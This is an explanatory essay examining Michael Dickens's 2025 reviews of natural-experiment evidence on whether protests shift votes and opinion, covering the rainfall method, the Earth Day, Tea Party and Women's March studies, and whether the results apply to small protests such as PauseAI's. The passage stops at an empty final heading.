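# Michael Dickens's review of the evidence on whether small protests work

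## The question and how Dickens chose the studies

Michael Dickens is a blogger and donor who favours pausing the development of the most capable AI systems. In 2025 he published three reviews of research on whether protests work. The first, *Do Protests Work?*, appeared on 18 April and covered large, nationwide demonstrations. *Do Small Protests Work?* followed on 4 November, and *Do Disruptive or Violent Protests Work?* on 19 November. Both November reviews also went out in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, which covers topics including AI risk and charitable giving.

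In 2024 Dickens gave money to PauseAI US, a group that organises protests. According to Holly Elmore, who runs them, their theme is either shutting down an AI company or getting an international treaty. A donation to such a group pays largely for demonstrations, which may be a cheap way to change policy if they win support but could also backfire by lowering support for the cause. PauseAI's protests are also small, so a donor needs to know whether protests work at all and whether the answer holds for small crowds.

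Dickens declared the donation as a conflict of interest and added that he "would prefer to find that protests work". He did not pre-register his method (fix his rules in public before seeing the results), but he did publish a list of the changes he made to it. He was also teaching himself some of the statistics. He says in a footnote that before writing the review he had never heard of Egger's test, a common check for publication bias (the distortion that arises when studies finding no effect are less likely to be published). Because he had a preferred answer and had not committed to a method in advance, other people need to be able to check how he selected studies, and his selection rule is at least short and explicit.

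### Social Change Lab's review

Dickens started with a literature review that James Ozden and Sam Glover wrote in 2022 for Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies social movements. The group also wrote for donors. In an early announcement, *Initial research on social movements & protest*, it reported a rough estimate that the climate group Extinction Rebellion had averted 16 tons of greenhouse gases per £1 spent. That would make Extinction Rebellion 12 times as effective as the Clean Air Task Force, then the climate charity that effective altruists recommended most highly. Social Change Lab called the estimate far from conclusive but a good enough reason to investigate further.

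Ozden and Glover rated their confidence in each finding by counting the supporting studies they judged robust. Seven or more made the evidence strong, three to six made it medium, and two or fewer, or mixed evidence, made it low. When the group announced its results online, a commenter objected that a count like this will support any conclusion once enough studies exist. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something that has no effect, about 50 would therefore come out significant, well above the seven needed for a strong rating.

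Ozden replied that the report was badly worded. He and Glover had looked for papers on both sides, and they meant the share of papers that supported a claim. They had found five robust studies on voting. Four showed significant positive effects, and the fifth showed negligible effects in some settings and significant ones in others. Ozden scored this as five out of five and put the probability of getting that result by chance at 0.05 to the fifth power, which he gave as 0.0003%.

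The calculation is off by a factor of ten. The fifth power of 0.05 is about 0.0000003, or 0.00003%, so the error understated his case. The assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger problem. Multiplying the probabilities treats the five studies as independent, but studies that share a method can share its faults. It also assumes that nobody ran any other studies. If researchers had run 100 studies of a useless tactic and journals had printed only the significant ones, a reader would find about five papers, all significant. Ozden granted that there was some publication bias. The results could also have an explanation other than luck. If popular causes attract protests, researchers who mistake the correlation for an effect of protest will get a positive result every time.

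The commenter accepted Ozden's clarification and came to trust parts of the work somewhat more, but still thought its conclusions overconfident for its methods.

### The filter

Dickens sorted studies by design rather than counting them. He kept only natural experiments that measured real-world outcomes, leaving out laboratory experiments and observational studies. In a natural experiment, chance events rather than researchers determine who is exposed to something, so researchers can separate its effect from other causes. He notes that nobody has run a randomised trial of real-world protest, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

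Dickens excluded laboratory studies because the support people express in a laboratory may not affect how they vote. For example, a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues found that people who read news articles about nonviolent protests become more likely to express support for the protesters' cause.

Observational studies compare places that had protests with places that did not, so they can mistake existing differences between those places for effects of the protests. Daniel Hungerman, one of the two economists behind the Earth Day study described below, gave an example on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. In 1970, one would expect a big Earth Day celebration in Boulder, Colorado, and a smaller one in Gary, Indiana. If Boulder later turns out greener than Gary, the celebration may have had nothing to do with it. A researcher can try to control for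 other factors, in effect comparing only towns with similar incomes, ages, schooling and so on, but this works only for factors that somebody measured. If concern about the environment was already rising faster in one of two otherwise similar towns, that rise would both draw more people to protests and shift later votes, and the researcher could not find it in census data to control for it.

The same problem affects case histories. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) describe Albion, Michigan, where a student named Walt Pomeroy led a river clean-up on the first Earth Day. The town got a park and a recycling centre, and Pomeroy went on to a career in conservation. The economists point out that the clean-up may not have caused these outcomes, since Albion's leaders may have drawn volunteers because they already seemed receptive, and Pomeroy might have had much the same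 career anyway.

Dickens claims that no amount of controlling for confounders fixes the problem. That is too strong for observational research in general, since a careful comparison can at least make some explanations less likely. But it is nearly right for protests, because the hidden factor (local support for the cause) is almost the same thing as the outcome.

The filter removed two of the five voting studies that Social Change Lab had relied on, one about Ku Klux Klan activity and one about protests and elections in Europe. That left three, on the Tea Party, civil rights and Black Lives Matter protests. Dickens added two more, on the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day. He searched for others with ChatGPT Deep Research but found it useless for judging quality. When he asked for only rigorous studies, the list did not seem to change, except that it now included a reason why each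 study was rigorous.

Dickens also excluded most of the research on how protests affect government policy and corporate behaviour, because it is observational. Comparing hundreds of counties requires a protest that took place in hundreds of counties, so every study he kept concerns a large, nationwide American movement. His filter made him more confident about cause and effect but removed most of the evidence about small protests, which bears directly on PauseAI. He still gave the excluded studies some weight, later telling a commenter that "a good chunk" of his confidence in protests came from other, weaker evidence.

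### The rainfall method and the first Earth Day

Most of the studies Dickens kept use the rainfall method. Rain keeps protesters away, so researchers compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. Rain should be as likely in sympathetic counties as in hostile ones. Dickens considers the Earth Day study the clearest example.

Between 20 and 25 million people, roughly one American in ten, took part in Earth Day on Wednesday, 22 April 1970. "Protest" describes the event only loosely, because people also held teach-ins, planted trees and picked up a lot of litter, much of it through schools.

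Hungerman and Moorthy began with the rain that fell in each county that day. From it they subtracted the county's average for 22 April over the years 1968 to 1990, because wet parts of the country differ permanently from dry ones and only unexpected rain is close to random. They also checked whether the day's actual rainfall, before that subtraction, went with what the 1970 census and similar records showed about counties in the same state, such as income, poverty and schooling, and found no significant relation overall. Finally they fitted an equation that, in simplified form, reads:

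*later outcome = constant + φ × (surprise rain on 22 April 1970) + controls + region + year + error*

The conclusion depends on φ. If Earth Day had no lasting effect, φ should be about zero, because there is no obvious reason why rain in 1970 would predict anything in 1985.

Rain on Earth Day did predict some later outcomes. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people who had been under 20 on Earth Day and lived in places where it had rained were more opposed to environmental spending. One standard deviation of extra rain (about 4 millimetres) went with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition. Birth defects between 1980 and 1988 were also more common where it had rained, by about 0.3 percentage points for every 10 millimetres. The proposed explanation is that the rain reduced local concern for the environment, which led to more pollution and therefore more harm to infants.

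Other results were weaker. Dickens summarises the survey finding as an effect on people's attitudes, but across respondents of all ages it disappears once Hungerman and Moorthy add their full set of controls. They found no reliable effect on birth weight. Of five air pollutants, only carbon monoxide rose significantly, and Dickens suspects a false positive. With five independent tests and no real effects, at least one result would look significant about 23% of the time. Hungerman and Moorthy reply that the other four pollutants can drift in from hundreds of miles away, so local activism should hardly affect them. That is reasonable, but even the carbon monoxide result loses significance with the full controls.

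### Placebo days and neighbouring counties

The placebo tests are the most persuasive part of the study. They repeat the analysis with rain on days when there was no protest, for which a sound method should find no effect. In charts covering each day of April 1970, Earth Day (22 April) stands out and the other days generally show no effect. Hungerman and Moorthy also ran the analysis on about 500 other April days between 1968 and 1990, and counted how often one of those days gave a larger estimate than Earth Day did. The table lists that share beside the ordinary p-value, the probability of a result at least as large if there were no effect.

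| Outcome | Ordinary p-value | Share of placebo days with a larger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Support for environmental spending, all ages | 0.584 | 0.358 |
| Support for environmental spending, under 20 in 1970 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.162 | 0.080 |
| Birth defects | 0.004 | 0.012 |

Placebo days also guard against spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring counties to share weather, which means that thousands of counties provide far fewer independent observations. One storm can soak several states, and if those states also happen to be shifting politically, the rain will seem to have caused the shift. An analyst who ignores this will calculate standard errors (a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance) that are much too small. In simulations for *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), a working paper, standard tests detected nonexistent effects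 in up to 99% of cases. If the false positive rate is anywhere near that high, raising 0.05 to the fifth power greatly understates the chance that five studies would all detect an effect that does not exist.

Rain on the placebo days, which are other days in April, falls in the same large patches as rain on Earth Day, so those days show how often patchy rain produces an impressive estimate by chance. Poliscidata's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* describes the same idea applied to American elections, with 73 years of past weather as the comparison. The two columns agree fairly well in the Earth Day study, and Dickens concludes that spatial autocorrelation is not a problem for it.

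The birth-defect result is less striking when compared with the placebo days. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimate is nearly five times its standard error, which would put the probability of a result this strong arising by chance at a few in a million. With full controls and the placebo days as the comparison, the probability is about one in 80. Rain on about six of the 503 placebo days was a better predictor than rain on Earth Day, so Dickens's remark that rain had no predictive power on any other day is true of his chart but not of the wider test.

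The method also assumes that rain kept people at home, and the evidence for this is thin. Hungerman and Moorthy used a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, only 48 of whom reported demonstrating in 1970. Most of their estimates suggest that rain reduced participation, but they call this evidence suggestive and sensitive to how they set up the analysis. A much larger survey from 2002 to 2014 adds a little support. In it, they found that 10 millimetres of rain on Earth Day lowered the share of people volunteering for environmental groups by about 4% relative to its usual level.

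The economists roughly estimate that 4 millimetres of rain cut participation in 1970 by about a twentieth. They also estimate that the same rain was associated with about 0.12 percentage points more birth defects, a rise of roughly a tenth on a base of around 1%. It is hard to believe that losing one participant in twenty caused that rise by itself a decade later. Good weather may also have made the events longer, better and more widely reported, as the economists suggest, or the estimate may be too high. Dickens did not calculate an effect per participant for Earth Day because he considered the turnout figures too noisy to divide by.

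### Other routes from rain to outcomes

The main published criticism of the rainfall method is that rain does many things besides keeping protesters at home. The method uses rain as what social scientists call an instrumental variable, which is valid only if rain affects the outcome solely through the protest. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) argues that each study that uses weather to isolate the effect of one thing is evidence that weather also works through that thing, which casts doubt on all the studies that use weather to isolate something else. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential violations of this condition. His calculations suggest that these other effects of weather could often be strong enough to overturn published results.

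Dickens also cites Heather Sarsons's *Rainfall and Conflict* (2015), which tests a well-known argument that low rainfall causes violence by making farmers poorer. Sarsons looked at Indian districts downstream of dams, where incomes depend much less on rain. Rain predicted riots there as well, so it must have affected them in some way other than through income.

Dickens calls such criticism fair but thinks it doesn't undermine the Earth Day study, because of the placebo days. Rain may worsen people's moods or keep them off the roads, but it does so on 21 April as much as on 22 April. If such effects explained the birth defects, rain on other days would predict them too. Leaving aside error and fraud, he thinks either Earth Day worked or 22 April 1970 was special in some way unconnected with Earth Day. The second possibility is hard to believe, especially since the organisers had picked a date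 with no major competing events.

*Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog about an early draft of Mellon's paper, raises a subtler worry. Researchers often adjust for a place's normal weather on a given date but not for the weather of the surrounding weeks, so rain on the day of a protest may be a proxy for a wet month. Hungerman and Moorthy largely meet this objection, because their day-by-day charts come from analyses that include rain on the other days of April 1970. The post also quotes a reader, Gaurav Sood, who complains that researchers can measure rain by duration or amount, over areas of any size, and so can pick whichever measure works best. This is less of a concern for Hungerman and Moorthy's birth-defect finding, which held under every measure of rain they reported.

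Placebo days cannot separate the effect of the protesters from the effect of everything else about the day. Rain on 22 April may have mattered because fewer people marched, because a school cancelled its clean-up, or because the local paper had no cheerful photographs to print. Only some of these effects of Earth Day are effects of protest. Each study also needs its own placebo tests, and in the study of the Black Lives Matter protests those tests failed.

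## Testing and combining the studies of large protests

### Black Lives Matter, 2020

Black Lives Matter protests spread across the United States after George Floyd's death in May 2020. In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used the rainfall method to estimate the protests' effect on that November's presidential election, and concluded that the protests raised the Democratic vote. The gain was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties with protests, compared with similar counties without them, according to *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact on US politics* (2025), a press release from King's College London, Klein Teeselink's university.

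Dickens first pooled Klein Teeselink and Melios's study with the others, then removed it when he reread the paper. They had run placebo tests on nine two-week periods, and in six of them rain had a statistically significant "effect" on the election. A sound method would usually find such an effect in none or one of the nine. Rain in the fortnight of 29 April, a month before the protests, had nearly the same estimated effect as rain in the fortnight of 25 May, when most of the protests took place.

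The two researchers suggest that wet weather persists, so a county with a rainy April often has a rainy June. Dickens thought this might be true but was not confident enough to rely on it. The sizes of the effects are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If only rain during the protests mattered, rain a month earlier should appear to have a fraction of the effect, in proportion to how well it predicts the later rain. The two effects would be nearly equal only if rain in the two periods were almost perfectly correlated. Putting both periods into one equation, as Hungerman and Moorthy did with the days around Earth Day, would test the explanation directly.

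The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. The main estimate is a gain of 3.3 percentage points of vote share (standard error 0.6) for each extra 1% of the population that protests. This model attributes part of each county's shift to shifts in neighbouring counties. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 11.9 points (standard error 2.9). Klein Teeselink and Melios had warned in a 2022 working paper that conventional methods overstate the effect about threefold. Dickens replies that a donor cares about the total effect of protests, including effects on neighbouring counties. That is true, but the unadjusted estimate may also include regional trends unrelated to protests.

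The published version adds a comparison of how counties with and without protests changed over time. The comparison is observational, so by Dickens's standards it isn't enough to establish the causal claim. Oddly, he still rates the study's quality as high in his summary table.

### Civil rights protests, 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) covers nonviolent and violent protests of the civil rights era, but Wasow applied the rainfall method only to the violent ones. Those protests reduced the Democrats' vote share among white voters by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.5). Dickens rated the evidence that violent protests backfired as medium quality, but he set aside the finding that nonviolent protests helped, because it is observational.

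That left two studies from which he could calculate the effect of each extra peaceful protester on votes.

### The Tea Party, 2009

The Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to the Democratic-led federal government, held its first large national rallies on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less, controlling for each county's usual chance of rain.

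In the rainy counties, the Republican vote at the next House elections, the 2010 midterms (Dickens misdates them to 2012), was lower by 1.04% of the population (standard error 0.30), or about 7% of the party's average vote. The Republican share of votes cast was 1.55 percentage points lower (standard error 0.69). The Democratic vote hardly differed, which suggests to Dickens that the rallies brought more Republicans to the polls without converting Democrats.

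Madestam and colleagues estimate the effect per protester by essentially dividing the change in votes due to rain by the change in attendance. Their figures imply that rain kept away about 0.08% of a county's population. Dividing rain's effect on Republican votes (1.04) by that figure gives roughly 12.6 votes for each extra protester. Dividing its effect on vote share (1.55) by the same figure gives 18.81 percentage points (standard error 7.85) for each extra 1% of the population that protests. At most about 0.3% of Americans attended, so a rally of 1% is well outside the data. Madestam and colleagues more cautiously report 1.9 points for each extra 0.1%.

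The division also assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing the number of protesters. Madestam and colleagues concede that rain may have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who came, or less newsworthy. Local newspapers in rainy areas published fewer articles about the Tea Party around the day of the rallies. If the reduced coverage lost the Republicans votes, the figure per protester is too high, although the rallies as a whole still had an effect.

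The checks on this study are much better than those on the Black Lives Matter study. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008. Madestam and colleagues also ran 627 placebo tests, using rain on April days between 1980 and 2008. Dickens reports that rain on the protest day had a larger effect than rain on almost any other day, with p-values only a bit higher than in the main analysis. This understates the difference for vote share, the outcome he later pools. About 9.1% of placebo days gave a larger estimate in either direction, compared with an ordinary p-value of about 2.5%. The evidence looks stronger when Madestam and colleagues combine all their outcomes, including donations, survey answers and votes in Congress, because only 2.9% of placebo days then gave a larger result.

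### The Women's March, 2017

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, first tried the rainfall method, but rain did not predict attendance. They then used an algorithm to select the best predictor from 50 weather variables. It selected temperature, measured by how unusually warm the day was for each county, and marches were smaller where the day was warmer than usual.

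Larreboure and González propose that on a warm winter day people have more appealing things to do outdoors than protest. This is plausible, but if cold weather had kept people at home, they could have explained that just as plausibly. Dickens saw no obvious problem with the method, but he was wary of the added complexity and rated the study medium.

The main result is that each extra 1% of the population marching raised the vote share of women candidates in the 2018 House elections by 9.62 points (standard error 3.44). For women and ethnic minorities together, the tables give 12.70 points and the text gives 12.95. Dickens noticed the mismatch and guessed that the researchers had revised their calculations without updating the text. He also noticed that they call 12.95 remarkably similar to the Tea Party figure of 12.59, but that figure counts votes rather than vote share, and the comparable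 Tea Party figure is 18.81.

The estimate of 9.62 is suspiciously large. About 1% of the population marched, so the estimate implies that the march added nearly ten points to women's vote share. That is more than the share's entire increase of 7.6 points, from 20.3% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2018.

The analysis may also reflect a difference between regions, the problem that caused the false positives in *Spurious Weather Effects*. In Larreboure and González's list of the counties with marches that had the most extreme temperatures, all 21 of the unusually cold ones are in the West, 13 of them in California, and all 22 of the unusually warm ones are east of the Mississippi. Support for women candidates could easily have followed a regional trend.

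Some of the checks are reassuring. The estimate grows when Larreboure and González leave out California, and temperatures on 21 January in the six previous years do not predict women's vote share in 2018. Their other main finding, that the march raised turnout, fails this second test. Temperatures on that date in 2014 and 2016 both predicted turnout in 2018, and the 2016 temperatures predicted it more strongly than temperatures on the day of the march.

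In their March 2021 draft, Larreboure and González wrote that political differences between warmer and colder counties disappeared after they added controls. The November version repeats this, but its table shows that warmer counties still had lower turnout in 2016, before the march. The main turnout analysis controls for that difference. When the researchers choose the controls themselves instead of using an algorithm, the estimate for women's vote share barely changes (9.54), but the standard error doubles to 6.84 and the estimate is no longer significant.

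It is also unclear whether votes for women measure the march's success, since women in both parties gained and the overall Democratic vote share did not change. Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* compared places at different distances from the protests. It found that more conservative women entered Republican primaries near the protests, but this did not lead them to win elections. Democratic women ran and won regardless of distance. The study's design would not pass Dickens's filter, but its results give some reason to doubt that local marches increased votes for Democratic women.

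### Pooling the results

Dickens combined the Tea Party and Women's March estimates with a random-effects model, a way of averaging studies that allows the true effect to differ from one study to the next. For the Women's March he used a larger standard error, 4.47, from a check for spatial autocorrelation. The model first estimates how much the true effects vary. The two results differ by 9.19 points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9.03. The model therefore puts nearly all of the gap down to chance and estimates a standard deviation between studies of only 1.19. It then weights each study as follows:

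*weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + between-study deviation²)*

The Tea Party study has about 25% of the weight and the Women's March study 75%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 18.81 + 0.75 × 9.62, or about 11.95, with a standard error of 4.00.

Dickens reports the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect equals the estimate than if it is zero. The estimate is 2.99 times its standard error, so the ratio is e^(2.99²/2), or about 87. This would be strong evidence if the studies behind it were sound. But there are only two, and three quarters of the headline figure comes from the one Dickens rated lower.

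He also pooled other outcomes, mostly the direct effects of weather on votes or opinions. The last column shows the results after he added imaginary studies that found no effect.

| Outcome | Protests included | Estimate (standard error) | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with null studies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share per protester | Tea Party, Women's March | 11.95 (4.00) | 87 | 3.6 |
| Vote share | Tea Party, Women's March, Earth Day | 1.59 (0.48) | 257 | 7.0 |
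| Vote share, rain only | Tea Party, Earth Day | 1.14 (0.42) | 39 | 3.8 |
| Vote share, violent protests included | The three above and civil rights | 1.06 (0.78) | 2.6 | not reported |
| Public support | Tea Party, Earth Day | 2.68 (2.32) | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The ratio of 257 may be less impressive than it looks, because there was no vote on Earth Day and Dickens used survey answers about environmental spending in place of vote share.

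Dickens also seems to have made a mistake in putting the studies on a common scale. The Tea Party study compares rain with no rain, while the Women's March study uses a continuous scale of temperature. Dickens used a method from the statistician Andrew Gelman, which treats a yes-or-no difference as equivalent to a change of two standard deviations. This method should raise the Women's March effect from 4.95 to about 8.3. Dickens lists 2.48, half the original, so he appears to have scaled it in the wrong direction. With the larger figure, the studies would agree much less and the evidence from this pool would be weaker. The headline estimate does not use this rescaling.

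Adding the civil rights study almost eliminates the evidence. Dickens thinks it is fair to keep violent protests separate because intuition and laboratory studies both suggest that they backfire. He also tested the hypothesis that violent and nonviolent protests have the same effect and rejected it, with a likelihood ratio of 55. However, all the data on violence in that test come from one study of the 1960s, so the test cannot separate the effect of violence from everything else that was different about that decade.

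### Stress tests

Dickens had too few studies to use the standard checks for publication bias, so he assumed that for each one there was an unpublished study of equal precision that had found no effect. This lowered the headline estimate from 11.95 to 6.43 and the likelihood ratio from 87 to 3.6. He concluded that his result was neither robust to publication bias nor particularly vulnerable to it. The claim that it was not particularly vulnerable is hard to accept, because two unpublished papers would be enough to remove most of the evidence. He also looked for hints in laboratory research on protest, where two statistical tests found no sign of bias. Published experiments reported larger effects than unpublished ones, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for the kind of protest.

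Putting the Black Lives Matter study back in lowers the estimate to 7.89 and the likelihood ratio to 7.6. Its result is positive, but it is precise and much smaller than the other two, so the effects of protests appear to vary a lot in the model, which weakens the case. If Dickens uses the version without the adjustment for neighbouring counties, the estimate is 11.89 and the ratio rises to about 480,000. The ratio is a poor guide to how sure anyone should be, because this one modelling choice changes it so much.

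A further test uses the less favourable error margins from the original papers. Widening the Tea Party standard error to match the placebo tests and using the Women's March result with hand-picked controls leaves the pooled estimate at about 12 but lowers the likelihood ratio to around 9.

Dickens also checked for fabricated data. In real data, the last digits of reported figures should be evenly spread, and the first digits should follow Benford's law, under which low digits are more common than high ones. The figures in all four papers on nonviolent protests passed both tests. Dickens notes that figures calculated from invented raw data would pass too.

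Dickens did not try to replicate any of the studies. The data for the Black Lives Matter, civil rights and Earth Day studies are public, but none of these studies contributes to the headline estimate.

The lack of pre-registration matters more for the secondary results. Dickens discloses that he switched to the common scale partway through. The switch raised the likelihood ratio for vote share from 18 to 257 and cut the one for public support from 54 to 2. In one passage of his review he still describes the evidence on public support as strong, apparently because he wrote it before the switch.

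### How likely is backfire?

Dickens used the pooled result to estimate the chance that a future protest would lower support for its cause. He assumed that the effects of protests follow a bell curve with a mean of 11.95 and a standard deviation of 1.19. Zero would then be ten standard deviations below the mean, so a backfire would be practically impossible. He warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

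The calculation treats the average effect as exact, but its standard error is 4.00. Including that uncertainty gives a standard deviation of √(1.19² + 4.00²), or about 4.2, and a probability of backfire of about 0.2%. That is still small, but it depends on the estimated spread of 1.19, and two studies can barely estimate a spread. The data cannot rule out a true spread of 8, which would make the 9.19 gap between the two results unsurprising and raise the probability of backfire to about 11%. Dickens's own pool for public support, which has more variation between studies, gives a probability of 18%.

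### Dickens's verdicts

Dickens upheld the main claims of Social Change Lab's review. The review gave a "strong" rating to the evidence that protests can have significant short-term effects and can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe. Dickens considered this rating defensible, though he could also see a case for "medium". However, the natural experiments are all from the United States, so they do not directly support the claim about Western Europe.

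He also agreed with the medium rating for the claim that protests can shift votes by 2–5%, saying the natural experiments found shifts of 1.55% to 5.54%. The upper figure seems to be the civil rights result, which was a loss of votes caused by violence. The largest gain in his table is 2.7 points, from the Black Lives Matter study he had excluded.

Elsewhere, Dickens understated the evidence. He wrote that none of the natural experiments tested the claims Social Change Lab rated low, including those about policy and long-term opinion. But Madestam and colleagues found that members of Congress from districts where rallies had no rain cast about one more conservative vote in 2010. The Earth Day surveys continued until 1993, so they bear on long-term opinion.

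Dickens mainly criticized how Social Change Lab handled individual studies. It wrote that Wasow's comparison of similar counties mimics an experiment, and it treated the Black Lives Matter result as causal. It also gave the vote share per protester in the Black Lives Matter study as 5.6, while the current version of the paper gives 3.3. Dickens allows that the higher number may have come from an earlier version.

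Dickens was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. He later told a commenter that he was perhaps only 75% confident in the meta-analysis itself. For someone who started with even odds, a likelihood ratio of 87 would justify about 99% confidence. The ratio of 3.6 from his harshest test for publication bias would justify about 78%, which is close to his 75%.

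## Whether the findings carry over to small protests

The natural experiments behind Dickens's verdict cover only large, nationwide American protests. Dickens pointed out that such widespread protests cannot have had aims far outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. He thought a protest for a more radical position might be more likely to backfire.

A commenter asked whether there was strong evidence for very large American protests and very little for smaller ones. Dickens agreed. He said he would expect small protests to work if large ones do, but that there was "minimal supporting evidence". He referred the commenter to an argument in his review for why small protests might fail even if nationwide ones succeed.

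In the Philosophical Multicore summary of his second review, *Do Small Protests Work?*, Dickens called the available evidence weak but suggested that small protests may be effective at winning public support. Eighteen days later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he wrote that he "couldn't find good evidence on small protests". He suspected that they help, but he was less confident about them than about nationwide protests.

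That suspicion rests largely on his expectation that what works for large protests also works for small ones. Whether this is reasonable depends on why large protests work. If they persuade people who see them, or make the participants more politically active afterwards, a small protest should do the same on a smaller scale. If they work by showing politicians how many voters care, a small protest may achieve nothing.

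The point about the Overton window is partly separate from size. A protest can be small because the public dislikes the cause, but also because the cause is new or the organisers have little money. Some evidence suggests that popularity matters. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a guide for animal advocates, describes an analysis of an animal protest in which people who already cared about animals reacted more positively and people with anti-animal views reacted more negatively. Faunalytics infers that protests for farmed animals, a relatively unpopular cause, may work less well than protests for other causes. These were initial reactions to one protest, so they are weak evidence of lasting changes of mind. Dickens suggested a broader test, which is to compare the effects of the animal welfare protests in the meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues with those of the protests about people.

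### How large the "large" protests were

The word "large" refers to the national totals. Turnout at the Tea Party rallies averaged about 160 to 290 people per county across the 2,758 counties in the study. Not every county had a rally, so the typical rally was bigger than that, but not all of the rallies were mass demonstrations.

The rainfall method also compares fairly small differences in attendance. Rain kept 0.08% of the population away from the Tea Party rallies, which is only 40 people in a county of 50,000. If the Tea Party study is right, a few dozen people staying home was enough to change how a county voted.

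This makes small protests look more promising, but those few dozen people were part of a national movement. Residents of both rainy and dry counties could follow it in the national news, and a local rally may have mattered because it showed them that their neighbours had joined. Fifty people outside an office, with no similar crowds elsewhere, might not have the same effect. The study can't test this, because all of its local rallies took place alongside the national movement.

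Small protests would be very hard to study directly. If 50 people protested in a city of 800,000, they would be about 0.006% of the population. At the Tea Party rate of 1.9 points for each extra 0.1%, they would shift the vote by about 0.12 points. The Tea Party study compared thousands of counties, and its standard error on the effect of rain was still 0.69 points. A single city's vote often moves by several points between elections for unrelated reasons. Small protests could therefore work just as well per person as the Tea Party rallies without a detectable effect on election results, so the lack of good evidence for them is only weak evidence that they fail.

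### What 50 people might achieve

At the Tea Party rate of 12.59 votes for each extra protester (standard error 4.21), 50 people would yield about 630 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 220 to 1,040. These were votes for a party on the ballot, and a group campaigning for an international treaty has no such party, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of political influence.

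The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the Tea Party estimate, not the more important question of whether influence grows in proportion to crowd size. The table shows what happens under four simple assumptions, using a rally of 500 people for comparison. At the Tea Party rate, that rally would be worth about 6,300 votes.

| Assumption | 50 people | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
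| Influence is proportional to size | 630 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| Audiences barely notice size | nearly 6,300 | nearly 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Protests of fewer than 100 have no effect | 0 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| A turnout below 100 signals weak support | −630 | 0 | 5,000 |

In the last row, a protest of 100 people has no effect on the vote. A larger one gains 12.59 votes for each person above 100, and a smaller one loses 12.59 votes for each person short of 100.

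We cannot tell from the large-protest data which row is right, because the rainfall method estimates the effect of extra protesters. Each extra protester adds 12.59 votes in both the first and last rows, so comparing wet and dry counties would give the same result for both, even though a protest of 50 people gains votes in one and loses them in the other. The third row would also give this result if the rallies in the data had more than 100 people.

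The second row seems to conflict with the Tea Party result, since a thinner crowd should hardly matter if audiences barely notice size. But rain may also have cancelled some rallies or kept reporters away. Dividing the lost votes by the number of missing protesters would then still give a positive figure per protester, even though crowd size was not the cause. To choose between the rows, researchers would need to compare small protests with no protest at all, in places where chance decided which happened.

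Zach Groff, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about the value of taking part in protests, suggested that the Tea Party figure might be too high for a standard protest, and especially for a large one. The Tea Party rallies were fairly small, so each additional person probably made more difference than they would in a big crowd. If he is right, small protests achieve more per person than large ones. That is a reasonable guess for protests the size of a Tea Party rally, but it may not hold for much smaller ones if people ignore a crowd until it reaches a certain size.

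### Effects on the public

A small protest can reach a wide audience if journalists cover it. Vox's *Media Coverage Has Blown Anti-lockdown Protests Out of Proportion* (2020) describes research on the American protests against COVID-19 restrictions that spring. The protests were small in both turnout and number of locations, but they made national headlines. Recent rallies against Donald Trump had been bigger but received less attention.

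This gives some support, at least for news coverage, to the assumption that audiences barely notice a protest's size. But the researchers studied protests that had already become famous, and generalizing from famous small protests overestimates the chance that the next one gets any coverage. Coverage also doesn't necessarily win support, and most people who saw the anti-lockdown protests on the news could have disliked them.

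In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons used Twitter data, Google searches, frequent surveys, election results and records of what politicians did to compare the periods before and after the start of each protest wave they studied. They also compared changes in places with more and less intense local protest. The protests generated a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. The exception was the Black Lives Matter wave after George Floyd's death, which increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues.

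Gethin and Pons's study would not pass Dickens's filter, because local protest intensity is not random, but it is still a reason for caution. If most nationwide waves of protest barely change opinion, it would be surprising if an isolated small protest changed it much. But Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they become violent. That makes the outcome in the last row of the table less likely, though people may react differently to a very small crowd than to a wave of protests.

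Holding many small protests might work better than holding one. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), one study found that each additional protest by Fridays for Future, the school climate strike movement, raised the Green Party's vote share by roughly 0.5%. The fund supports climate activists, so it has an interest in this result. The study counts protests rather than protesters, which is closer to what a small group decides when it plans a year of events. But Fridays for Future was a mass movement with a popular cause, so the finding has much the same limits as the American natural experiments.

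### Effects on politicians

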